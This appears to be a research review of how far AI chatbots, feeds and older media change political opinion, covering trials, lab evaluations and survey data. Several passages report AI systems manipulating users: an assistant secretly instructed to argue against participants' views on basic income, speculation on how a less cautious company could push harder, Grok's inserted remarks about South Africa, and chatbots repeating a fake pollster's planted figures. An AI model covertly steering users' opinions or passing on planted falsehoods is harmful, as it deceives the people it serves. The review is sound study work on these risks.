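Studies also disagree about which kind of post-training makes a model more persuasive. Dalmiere and colleagues trained a small model in three stages, first on text from conspiracy websites, then on examples of persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had persuaded people more than the other. They then had people read the model's arguments on ten American issues. The second stage increased the change in readers' attitudes by 73%, or 0.3 standard deviations, and the third added no measurable improvement. Hackenburg's study found the reverse, with gains from training a model to tell better replies from worse ones but not from training it to imitate good examples.

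The models' starting points probably explain much of this. Hackenburg's models could already hold a sensible conversation, so they had little to learn from imitating other chatbots, whereas a model just trained on conspiracy websites could improve a good deal by learning from well-ordered arguments. Dalmiere and colleagues also drew their pairs from the same collection as their examples, so the third stage added little new information. They did not preregister their plan, and they measured attitudes immediately after each text. Both studies found that training can make a small, unpersuasive model considerably more persuasive, but neither found a large gain for a model that was already persuasive.

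### Three meanings of "superhuman persuasion"

The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* mentions that OpenAI head Sam Altman has warned of "superhuman persuasion". The phrase can mean at least three things: persuading better than an average person, better than the best professionals, or convincing nearly anyone of nearly anything. The strong version of the claim requires something close to the third meaning.

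AI is probably already more persuasive than an ordinary person, although the older evidence points to a tie. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined studies that compared models with people and found a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The results varied with the model, the type of conversation and the subject. Together these three factors explained 82% of the differences between studies, but with so few studies, almost any three factors might fit well. An average over older models and short texts is also weak evidence about a current chatbot in a long conversation. Such a chatbot can produce 22 relevant facts in nine minutes, which few ordinary people could do, even if a third of the facts were wrong.

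It is plausible but unproven that AI can persuade people better than elite human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that it could, because it can produce information almost instantly, but their experiments included no human persuaders. Chen and colleagues' chatbots were more persuasive than a campaign video, but the video lasted only a minute and could not answer questions. A fair test would give experienced canvassers or debaters the same nine minutes with similar participants, and perhaps let them use a search engine.

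No effect in these experiments comes near the third. Even with everything combined, people who began by disagreeing moved 26 points on average. Someone who started at 20 out of 100 would end at 46, still slightly opposed, and part of the change would fade within a month. The scale left room for larger effects, since that person could have moved another 54 points.

### The newest models

Some AI companies now test for this ability before they release a model. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes Gemini 3 Pro as better at manipulation than a baseline without AI, but not significantly better than earlier Gemini models. Gemini 3 Pro had much greater general ability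 than those models, so this is some evidence that persuasiveness does not rise automatically with general ability. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, then its most capable models, had not reached any of its critical capability levels either. This result is less informative, because a model could become much more persuasive and still not reach a threshold for severe harm.

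Many other evaluations use no people. According to a speaker in the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, automated tests are the most common kind, and some have the model talk to a simulated user. These tests are cheap enough to repeat for every new model, but the results depend heavily on how easy the simulated user is to persuade. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), the same method of persuasion succeeded 89% to 100% of the time on three older benchmarks, but 37% on a new one with more psychologically realistic targets.

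The choice of target can even change which model appears most persuasive. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared two targets played by language models with a third that used a statistical model of how beliefs depend on each other. Trivial arguments moved the first two too far, much as digital twins in earlier studies followed the crowd too readily. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked substantially less persuasive against the third target. A rising score against targets played by language models may therefore mean only that a model has become better at persuading other language models.

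### Is there a ceiling?

The listener's own limits, such as attention, may cap persuasion no matter how good models become. If models persuade mainly by giving information, they can persuade people only as fast as people can take it in. At 0.3 points per claim, adding 50 points would require about 167 extra claims, or one every three seconds of a nine-minute conversation. Nobody could absorb them all, and the later ones would surely persuade less than the first.

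Prior knowledge also limits persuasion. People have already heard most of the arguments about a famous candidate, which is probably why chatbots changed Americans' views of Harris and Trump so little. Distrust is a third limit. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and it persuaded them less if they had been led to see it as politically biased. A chatbot notorious for changing people's minds would presumably be less persuasive for the same reason.

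If these limits matter most, each new generation of models should add less than the one before. Effects should stay small on familiar subjects however clever the model is, and should shrink as the public learns who controls it. Post-training commercial models added only 0.6 points, which looks like an early sign of this. But Hackenburg and colleagues suggest instead that those models' drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much. The method could also choose only among drafts written under the same instruction, so a less restricted version might do better.

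The argument against a ceiling on persuasion is that researchers have mostly tested strangers exchanging text for a few minutes. An assistant that someone uses every day could spread those 167 claims over a year and earn trust that a stranger lacks. If so, its influence should grow the longer the person uses it. The two closest trials, one with five days of use and the other with several weeks, found little sign of this, but neither had a familiar assistant argue openly about politics.

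Voice might also make a model more persuasive, and testing it would help show how persuasion works. People speak more slowly than they read, so a spoken conversation conveys fewer claims per minute. In the same amount of time, a voice assistant should persuade less than a text chatbot if persuasion depends mostly on claims, and more if it depends mostly on warmth and trust.

The amount of training data may also matter. Hackenburg and colleagues' method learned from about 56,000 conversations, which a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect in minutes. If persuasion depends on subtle patterns that only appear in enormous samples, the companies with the most users should develop an increasing advantage in persuasion. But the small benefit of personal data suggests that a few good arguments work on nearly everybody, in which case extra data would add little after the first few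 thousand conversations.

Repeating the British experiment with the best models of late 2026 would help settle this. It should use the same statements and include the March 2025 version of GPT-4o for comparison, because results can shift between samples, as they did when Grok 4 scored lower in Chen and colleagues' second trial. If the new models' best combination stayed within a few points of the old 15.9, despite their much greater general ability, that would be strong evidence for a limit on how much a single conversation can persuade. An effect of 30 points would be good reason to take the strong version more seriously.

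## How many people a persuasive chatbot reaches

In most of the trials behind the third premise, researchers paid people to discuss an assigned political topic with a chatbot. Outside a trial, people choose whether to talk to a chatbot and what to talk about. The fourth premise, that enough people receive AI messages, therefore needs evidence from ordinary use. The most direct evidence is the eight-week field experiment that Velez and colleagues released in November 2026.

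### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person first has to receive a message, which means noticing and understanding it, and then has to accept it:

P(change) = P(receive) × P(accept, if received)

Zaller argued that interest in politics has opposite effects on the two steps. People who follow politics closely hear most messages, but they know enough to reject many of them. People who ignore politics would be easier to persuade, but they seldom hear anything. Invented figures for the tram campaign show what follows:

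| | Receive the message | Accept it, if they receive it | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow politics closely | 80% | 2% | 1.6% |
| Follow it now and then | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Ignore it | 5% | 20% | 1% |

If the three groups are equally large, the campaign changes the minds of 2.2% of the town. A survey experiment that showed everybody the same message would change the minds of 10.7%. The effect in the experiment would also be largest among people who ignore politics, although the real campaign persuades very few of them.

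Hackenburg and his colleagues, who run chatbot trials, called people's willingness to hold long political discussions outside a survey a "critical bottleneck". Rand, who also runs such trials, makes the same point in a Cornell University article by Waldron (2026), *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. Chen, Kalla and four colleagues apply Zaller's two steps to chatbots in *A framework to assess the persuasion risks* (2026). On this view, a campaign choosing between a chatbot and a leaflet has to consider the cost of getting a voter into the conversation as well as the conversation's effect.

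### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

Velez and colleagues built their own assistant, with web search, voice and file uploads, so that they could change its instructions. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to it. In August 2026, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

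- Stealth (1,422 people): a secret instruction told the assistant to argue against the participant's existing view on a universal basic income.
- Control (1,106 people): the assistant had no such instruction.
- Overt (632 people): the assistant had no such instruction either, but the final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that set out to change the participant's view on basic income.

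The secret instruction allowed the assistant to bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the conversation had already turned to something like jobs, taxes or automation. The researchers chose this issue to give covert persuasion a good chance of working. Few politicians talk about basic income, so most Americans probably have no firm view of it, and it is easy to connect to everyday worries about money. The researchers paid participants $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

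The table shows how far each treatment moved people towards the side the AI argued for.

| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Effect on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Effect on a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| Range for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

In the vote figures, support for a payment of $1,500 a month counts as a yes, and a neutral or opposed answer counts as a no. The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero on the full scale and indistinguishable from it when answers are counted as votes. Seven weekly surveys during the trial found no detectable effect and no clear sign that one was building up.

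The comparison is somewhat unfair to stealth persuasion. Participants answered the questions immediately after the overt conversation, while some of the stealth group had last read an argument about basic income weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey a month later but dropped it because the stealth effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 21 points would have lasted.

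### Too few mentions, or too weak a message?

The researchers had expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to see a mention of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on its home page. Exposure almost doubled in the remaining three weeks, but 40% of the stealth group still never saw a mention. Overall, the assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

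Part of the small effect therefore reflects people the message never reached, like the voters in the tram trial who did not open the link. Velez and colleagues used the same calculation as in that trial to estimate the effect on people the message did reach. The secret instruction raised the share of people who received at least one argument for the intended side by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, the effect on these people was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.067 standard deviations. The published estimate, which uses unrounded figures, is 0.068.

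That is still less than a fifth of the overt effect. The tenfold gap between stealth and overt persuasion therefore has two parts: about half the people in stealth conversations received no argument, and those who did moved only about a fifth as far as people in overt conversations. The stealth arguments were thin, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in overt conversations.

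More exposure did not have a visibly larger effect. The researchers used participants' earlier conversations to predict how many opportunities to persuade each would give the assistant. The third of participants with the most predicted opportunities went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, and the third with the fewest had 0.78, yet the first group's opinions shifted no more. This is weak evidence, though, because if every persuasive conversation had the same effect, a difference of about one conversation would add only about 0.03 standard deviations, which is too little for a trial of this size to detect.

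A pilot that Velez and colleagues ran with the same participants helps explain why the later effect on basic income was so small. For a week in July, a secret instruction had the assistant argue that social media is good for mental health, while other participants got a balanced version. The researchers paid people to discuss social media, so the assistant didn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. The secret instruction moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect on basic income. About 0.10 remained after three weeks, and a statistically insignificant 0.03 after nine weeks.

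The pilot was not preregistered and concerned a different issue, but it suggests that a chatbot can persuade without admitting that it is trying to, provided the user is already talking about the subject. If so, covert persuasion is a greater danger on questions that users raise themselves than on those that the chatbot's controller has to work into the conversation.

### What a less cautious company could do

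A company could tell its assistant to be pushier. Persuasion was scarce partly because the assistant had been told to be restrained. The researchers classified an average of about 18 conversations per participant as offering an opening for basic income, and the assistant took only 11% of those openings. If it had taken every one, it would have raised the subject with the average participant about 18 times in eight weeks instead of about twice.

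Velez and colleagues argue that users would notice attempts to persuade them, and some noticed even the restrained version. The stealth group was more likely than the control group to say that the assistant felt biased and was trying to persuade them, by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. It was also less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it, by 0.11 standard deviations. Clumsier attempts can be more conspicuous, as with Grok's unprompted claims about South Africa in May 2025.

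These reactions would deter a company only if users acted on them, and it isn't clear that they would. The stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the other groups did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid participants to use it regularly, so this doesn't show what unpaid users would have done. People who depend on an assistant for their work might put up with a lot of bias before switching to another.

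Another test suggests that overt persuasion lowers the quality of replies. The researchers took 437 messages that had led the assistant to mention basic income and generated a new reply to each under the overt instruction. They then scored both replies with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The stealth reply scored higher in 67% of all pairs, and in 80% of those where the overt reply brought up basic income. A company that made its assistant argue more would probably make it worse at answering questions, which competitors could exploit.

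Persuasion was easier in this experiment than it would normally be because the issue was obscure, the researchers paid participants to use the assistant, and they changed the product to create openings for persuasion. People hold firmer views on abortion and immigration, and those subjects offer fewer openings. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems.

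Other features of the trial made persuasion harder. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions and did not train the models to persuade, although such training had considerably increased the effect of weaker models in the British experiments. Participants had used the assistant for only a month. They also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material, which may have made them more wary. The trial is good evidence that a quiet change to a chatbot's instructions does little within two months, but much weaker evidence about what a company could do with several years, better training and no fear of discovery.

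### How often people talk politics with chatbots

A persuader has the best openings when users raise politics themselves. Anthropic has released the most detailed figures on how often they do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September:

| Subject | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues, broadly | 5.75% |
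| Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |

Someone who had ten chatbot conversations a week and discussed elections at the average rate would do so about once every 20 weeks. In practice, a few people probably have most of the election conversations, and many have none.

Estimates of how much chatbot use is political vary with the definition and the product. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis in the newsletter Free Systems, counted only conversations mainly about politics and public records, and found that they made up about half a percent of Claude conversations in April and May 2026. Only 3% of those ended in advice or a recommendation. Jonathan Nagler of New York University studied two collections of conversations, one from Grok and one from ChatGPT users who donated their data, and found that between 5%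 and 18% of queries were political. Bode and Groome (2026) report in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that these users, too, asked for facts much more often than for judgements.

People talk to chatbots about elections much more as a vote approaches. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in September. A persuader could concentrate on the last days of a campaign, when an effect would have little time to fade before the vote. In 2024, election-related activity made up just over 1% of Claude use in the weeks before the vote, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*. But that figure included other companies' use of Claude in their own software, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

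Surveys are a better guide to how many people are involved than shares of conversations, which don't count people. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, in which 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the elections. An earlier poll of 1,892 registered voters, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, found that 15% planned to seek political information from chatbots. The difference may come from the wording or from who took part, but people also tend to plan more research than they do.

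Even if all of Pew's 8% had a conversation as effective as the overt one about basic income, the average effect across all adults would be 1.7 percentage points. These people are also divided among several competing chatbots, so no single company could reach them all. If Zaller is right, many of them follow politics closely and would be harder to persuade than the average participant in a trial.

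However, Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Even voters who follow national politics know little about these contests, so the people who ask may be easy to reach and persuade. Ordinary campaigns also have their largest effects in such contests.

*‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes several voters who turned to chatbots for help. Mia Taylor, a Democrat in Los Angeles, photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. It declined at first. When she asked for strategic options to help stop the Republican candidate for mayor, it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another Democrat. Robert Siebelink had 61 candidates for governor of California to choose from. He uploaded his ballot, asked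 which candidates were closest to his values and finished in less than half an hour.

Both voters had already decided what they wanted and asked the chatbot which candidate would provide it. A biased chatbot could have influenced that choice without arguing about values, by describing one candidate a little more favourably. None of the persuasion trials measured this kind of influence. Voters who had gone to a chatbot to save time would also be unlikely to check its answer. A handful of interviews can't show how common such voters are, but the 0.01% figure from September suggests they were rare outside the final weeks.

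### What it costs a campaign to start a conversation

AI companies already have users, but a campaign with its own chatbot has to find them. Recruitment for the field experiment gives some idea of how hard that is. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters, offered them money, and enrolled 4,423, or about one in 1,100. At that rate, a tram campaign that wrote to all 40,000 adults in a town would get 36 people. A campaign might do considerably better, because a ten-minute chat is a much smaller commitment than a three-month study, but it might also do worse, because people may trust a university more.

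The people who accept may also not be the ones a campaign needs to persuade. Republicans made up 26% of those invited but only 16% of those who ended up in the experiment, while the share of Democrats rose from 43% to 52%. A Democratic campaign that recruited this way would mostly be talking to its own supporters.

The researchers paid each participant $10 for the final survey, which included the overt conversation. If the conversation moved 21 people in 100, each hypothetical vote cost roughly $48. That is much less than the $200 or so that Hewitt and colleagues assumed for television advertising in a Senate race. But the estimate leaves out recruitment costs and any fading of the effect, and it concerns an obscure policy. In the American presidential trial, each chatbot moved the vote by perhaps 1.1 to 1.5 points, so at the same $10 per conversation, a vote would cost between $670 and $910.

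Stealth persuasion would be a poor use of a campaign's money. Paying each person $4 a week for eight weeks costs $32, so an effect of one percentage point would cost $3,200 per vote, and the true effect may be zero. But a company that secretly instructed a chatbot people already used would pay almost nothing per vote. The main drawback would be the risk of getting caught, which Velez and colleagues think is substantial because outsiders can regularly send a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers change.

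People also dislike the idea of a campaign's chatbot contacting them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of campaign contact about an issue they cared about. They randomly varied whether the contact aimed to inform or to persuade, and whether it came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. In both countries, people found contact that aimed to persuade less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions, and it lowered their trust in the organisation behind it.

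Using AI had similar effects whatever the aim. People also said they would be more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. The AI penalty appeared consistently in five of the study's six outcomes, but not in willingness to take part in the conversation. The evidence is therefore stronger that AI contact would damage a campaign's reputation than that it would put people off talking to the chatbot. Participants were also judging a description, and might react differently to a chatbot that answered their questions well.

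### Will reach grow as assistants spread?

Chatbot use is growing, so these figures may soon be out of date. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that 49% of American adults had used chatbots by 2026, up from 33% in 2024. About a quarter use them daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15% in a year, according to *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026). If it kept growing by six percentage points a year, it would pass half of all adults in about six years.

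The objection is right that reach in 2026 is a poor guide to reach in 2032, and Velez and colleagues expect that opportunities for persuasion may grow. But the number of users is only part of a persuader's problem. Everyone in the field experiment had an assistant, and most used it regularly, yet four in ten of the stealth group never encountered the message. Only about 0.7% of all conversations were about the midterms, even though the treatment period ended five weeks before the election. More users would mean more political conversations in total, but the average user might still have very few.

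The fourth premise holds fully only if people rely on chatbots for politics as well as for everyday tasks. There is little sign of that so far. Haner reports that 65% of adults never get news from chatbots and that only 1% prefer them to other sources. This could change if most people came to rely on assistants for all kinds of information, as in Barnes's scenario, where an assistant filters its users' news.

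The companies can also increase reach without waiting for users to change their habits. In the field experiment, a news story and some suggested questions added as much reach in three weeks as would have taken another 11 weeks at the earlier pace, without requiring the assistant to argue more forcefully. Products that show people AI text unasked have an even larger audience. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of American adults come across these summaries at least sometimes. A summary of a few lines can't answer objections or build a case over seven turns, but it reaches people who would never discuss politics with a chatbot.

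## Steering by controlling what people see

A chatbot can persuade only the people who talk to it. Whoever runs a social media feed, a search page or a school system already has an audience, and can influence it by deciding what it sees. The executive in AI Futures Project's story takes over mostly in this way. Someone who wanted the town to back the tram line would have at least four options:

- Ranking: the local feed puts posts in favour of the tram at the top and posts against it further down.
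- Omission: the town's news site never mentions that the tram will cost twice as much as planned.
- Default answers: an assistant that people ask about the tram calls it "the council's plan to cut traffic", and most of them read no further.
- Imitated agreement: hundreds of invented residents write that they can't wait for the tram to open.

For all four, it helps to separate output, exposure and changed opinion. Output is how much slanted material someone produces, and exposure is how much of it people see. Both can be large without anyone changing their mind.

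### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Most large feeds rank posts by how likely each user is to click, watch or comment. During the 2020 American election, Meta worked with academics to change this ranking for users who had agreed to take part.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language. Yet their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the two parties did not change significantly.

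Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ran a three-month trial with 23,377 Facebook users around the 2020 US election. They lowered the ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, which cut these posts from about 54% to 36% of what users saw. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including opinions of the candidates and belief in false claims. Removing political advertisements during the same election did not measurably change opinions either.

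These trials are good evidence against the idea that feeds were quickly transforming people's politics, but they leave room for smaller effects. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. Politics made up about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw, so even a large change to the feed altered few political posts. The team also reduced partisan material, partly for ethical reasons, whereas a controller who wanted to push people to one side would increase it.

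### X's feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the platform's help. In 2023, X let users choose between a feed ranked by its algorithm and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table shows the effects in percentage points.

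| | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |

None of the figures in the last column differs significantly from zero, although that part of the trial had three times as many people. Switching the algorithm on moved opinion 0.12 standard deviations to the right on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. It did not change which party people identified with or how they felt about the parties.

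Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm has a lasting effect on people because it changes which accounts they follow. It showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts by news organisations 58% less often. People who switched it on also began to follow more conservative activists. If they had later switched it off, those activists' posts would still have appeared in their feeds. If this explanation is right, switching off an algorithm that people have used for years reveals little about its earlier effects, and the Meta trials could have missed them.

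The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The researchers could check which accounts people followed for only 556 of those who started on the chronological feed. About 12% of those who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account, compared with 8% of the others, a difference of about ten people. Users who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently from those who had kept the default.

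Other differences between the trials probably matter too. About half the posts that participants saw on X were political, far more than on Facebook. Gauthier and colleagues also asked about current events, and people change their minds about those more easily than about party. Their result on party feeling agrees with Meta's. The effect they found on X was about as large as the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

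The X trial doesn't show that anyone was steering opinion on purpose. An earlier study had found that the platform's algorithm favoured right-wing posts in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company. An algorithm designed only to hold users' attention may have this effect by accident. If so, someone who set out to change opinion could presumably do more. The effect was concentrated among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

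### Rankings that researchers designed

Researchers can also rerank a feed themselves with a browser extension. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did this to the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Moving these posts down made participants feel 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and adding more made them feel 2.5 degrees colder. Three quarters of the participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

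*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five feed rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once. Four aimed to reduce hostility between the parties, and the fifth added news stories to improve people's knowledge of current events. The 9,386 participants used a browser extension for up to six months around the 2024 election. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on average, and a broader index of hostility fell by 0.03 standard deviations. Up to six months of treatment had no larger effect than the single week in Piccardi's study, which is some evidence that such effects do not keep growing. But the two studies used different rankings, and Stray's extension did not work on phone apps, where people could still see the ordinary feed.

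Neither experiment found that reranking drove many users away. Piccardi and colleagues detected no change in time spent on X, and in Stray's trial people spent slightly more time on X, though slightly less on Facebook and Reddit. This makes ranking a more convenient way to steer people than a pushy chatbot, whose users may notice that its answers have got worse. However, while both teams changed how people felt about their opponents, neither tried to move them towards a particular policy or candidate.

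### Television, censorship and schoolbooks

Studies of older media have measured the effects of much longer and heavier exposure. Fox News, a conservative television channel, started in October 1996 and reached some American towns years before others, depending largely on deals with local cable companies. DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007), in *The Fox News Effect*, compared 9,256 towns and found that the channel's arrival raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points between 1996 and 2000. They estimated that it gained Republicans about 200,000 votes nationwide in the 2000 election, which George W. Bush won by carrying Florida with a margin of 537 votes.

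The effect on viewers was larger than the effect on whole towns, because most people in those towns did not watch. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculate a persuasion rate, which is the share of people a message wins over among those who received it and did not already agree. If a viewer is anyone who recalled watching in the past week, Fox News persuaded 3% to 8% of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican. The rate is 11% to 28% if only people who watched for at least half an hour at a time count, because the same votes come from a smaller audience.

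The effect did not fade between 2000 and 2004, and it may have grown as the audience did. People watch a channel more if it has a convenient position in the cable line-up, and the economists Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used this to estimate that Fox News may have added around six points to the Republican vote by 2008. That is far more than any ordinary campaign achieves in a presidential race, but it took over a decade, and the estimate depends on a statistical model rather than an experiment.

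Between 2004 and 2010, China's government introduced new high school politics textbooks, one group of provinces after another, with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University and compared those who had used the new books for three years with those, often just a year older, who had used the old ones. The new books made students trust officials more, see China as more democratic and doubt free markets more. They did not significantly change students' sense of national identity, and they moved views on the environment away from what the government wanted. Students who had used the new books invested less in stocks and bonds, but were not significantly more or less active in politics.

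In VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology*, the same researchers estimate from an earlier version of the study that the books persuaded about 20% of the students who would otherwise have disagreed with the government. Views on Chinese democracy moved by about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is less than the 0.36 that Velez and colleagues measured immediately after one overt conversation, but these students had left school one to several years earlier.

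A 20% persuasion rate would raise a belief held by 30% of the population to 44%, well short of the 80% in the strong version of the claim. The whole system of schools, news and censorship may have a larger effect, since the survey only compared two sets of books from the same government. The students were also an elite group with a reputation for criticising the state, and the researchers think others might be easier to persuade.

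### What a monopoly adds

An outlet with a monopoly can keep other messages from reaching people as well as add its own, which an outlet with competitors can't do. Suppose news of the tram's higher cost would cut support from 43% to 35%. If the town has only one news site, leaving out the story keeps support eight points higher. If half the adults also read a second site that reports it, leaving it out keeps support only four points higher, and less once those readers talk to their neighbours. This fits DellaVigna and Kaplan's finding that Fox News had a smaller effect in towns with more cable channels.

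A monopoly can also make people stop looking for alternatives. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing 18 months of free access to tools for bypassing China's internet censorship. Fewer than 5% of the students who received only the tools used them to read foreign news, according to *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI. Other students also received newsletters and quizzes with small prizes for the first four months. They began reading the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* for about six minutes a week and continued after the prizes stopped.

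Despite this modest amount of reading, the newly exposed students reported 21% less trust in the government and were 64% more likely to plan to study abroad. Some of the information also spread between roommates. Students whose roommates followed foreign news were about 13 percentage points more likely to correctly answer quiz questions about events the roommates had read about.

The Chinese government's advantage therefore comes partly from its ability to compel attention and from people's habit of not looking elsewhere. Students had to learn the textbooks for an exam, whereas the stealth chatbot failed because its message often never reached its target. The textbooks worked even though students knew who had written them and could find other views online.

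An AI company has neither advantage as long as people use several assistants and feeds. A government that allowed only assistants it controlled could have both. Chinese chatbots already leave things out. *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a 2025 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, describes DeepSeek as a system that "self-censors in real time". The number of independent sources probably matters more for this kind of influence than how persuasive any one of them is.

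### Slanted answers and suggestions

Changing an AI system's answers is easier than rewriting a country's textbooks, because a single edit can alter what a chatbot tells everyone who uses it. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to its replies on X, even when people had asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the remarks were so out of place. An answer about South Africa that merely left something out would have been harder to spot. Nobody measured whether Grok changed any opinions.

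Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text for one side. Their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's position.

Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues (2026) found the same in two further experiments with 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Attitudes shifted by roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. This is about the same as the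 shift from the overt conversation in the trial by Velez and colleagues.

Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warnings about the bias did not prevent the shift, and that suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers' explanation is that people persuade themselves by writing the biased view in their own post. This can't be the whole explanation if, as Particle.news reports, opinions also moved among people who did not accept the suggestions. Those people may have learned new arguments from reading the suggestions.

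Chatbots with a hidden slant appear to have a similar effect. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher et al., 2024), people discussed political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without being told which it was. According to *Beyond Western Politics* (2025), participants tended to adopt opinions and make decisions that matched the chatbot's bias. In all these experiments, however, the researchers assigned the political topic. A writing assistant that people use mainly for work emails would rarely suggest anything about the death penalty.

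### An invented pollster

Outsiders can also influence AI answers by planting false information where the systems will find it. During the 2026 midterm campaign, a firm called Wedgewood Polls published a series of election polls. On 20 October it admitted that it had "no history, formal credentials, or real data" behind most of them.

Innovating for the Public Good had been collecting answers from seven AI and search services to common questions about 63 close races. It found Wedgewood's figures in 869 answers, covering 15 races (*Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers*, 2026). Copilot repeated them most often (298 answers), followed by ChatGPT (258) and Claude (147). Gemini repeated them in only 13. In a set of 122 answers about Georgia, 34 presented a Wedgewood poll as the latest survey. None of the answers the organization reviewed questioned the firm.

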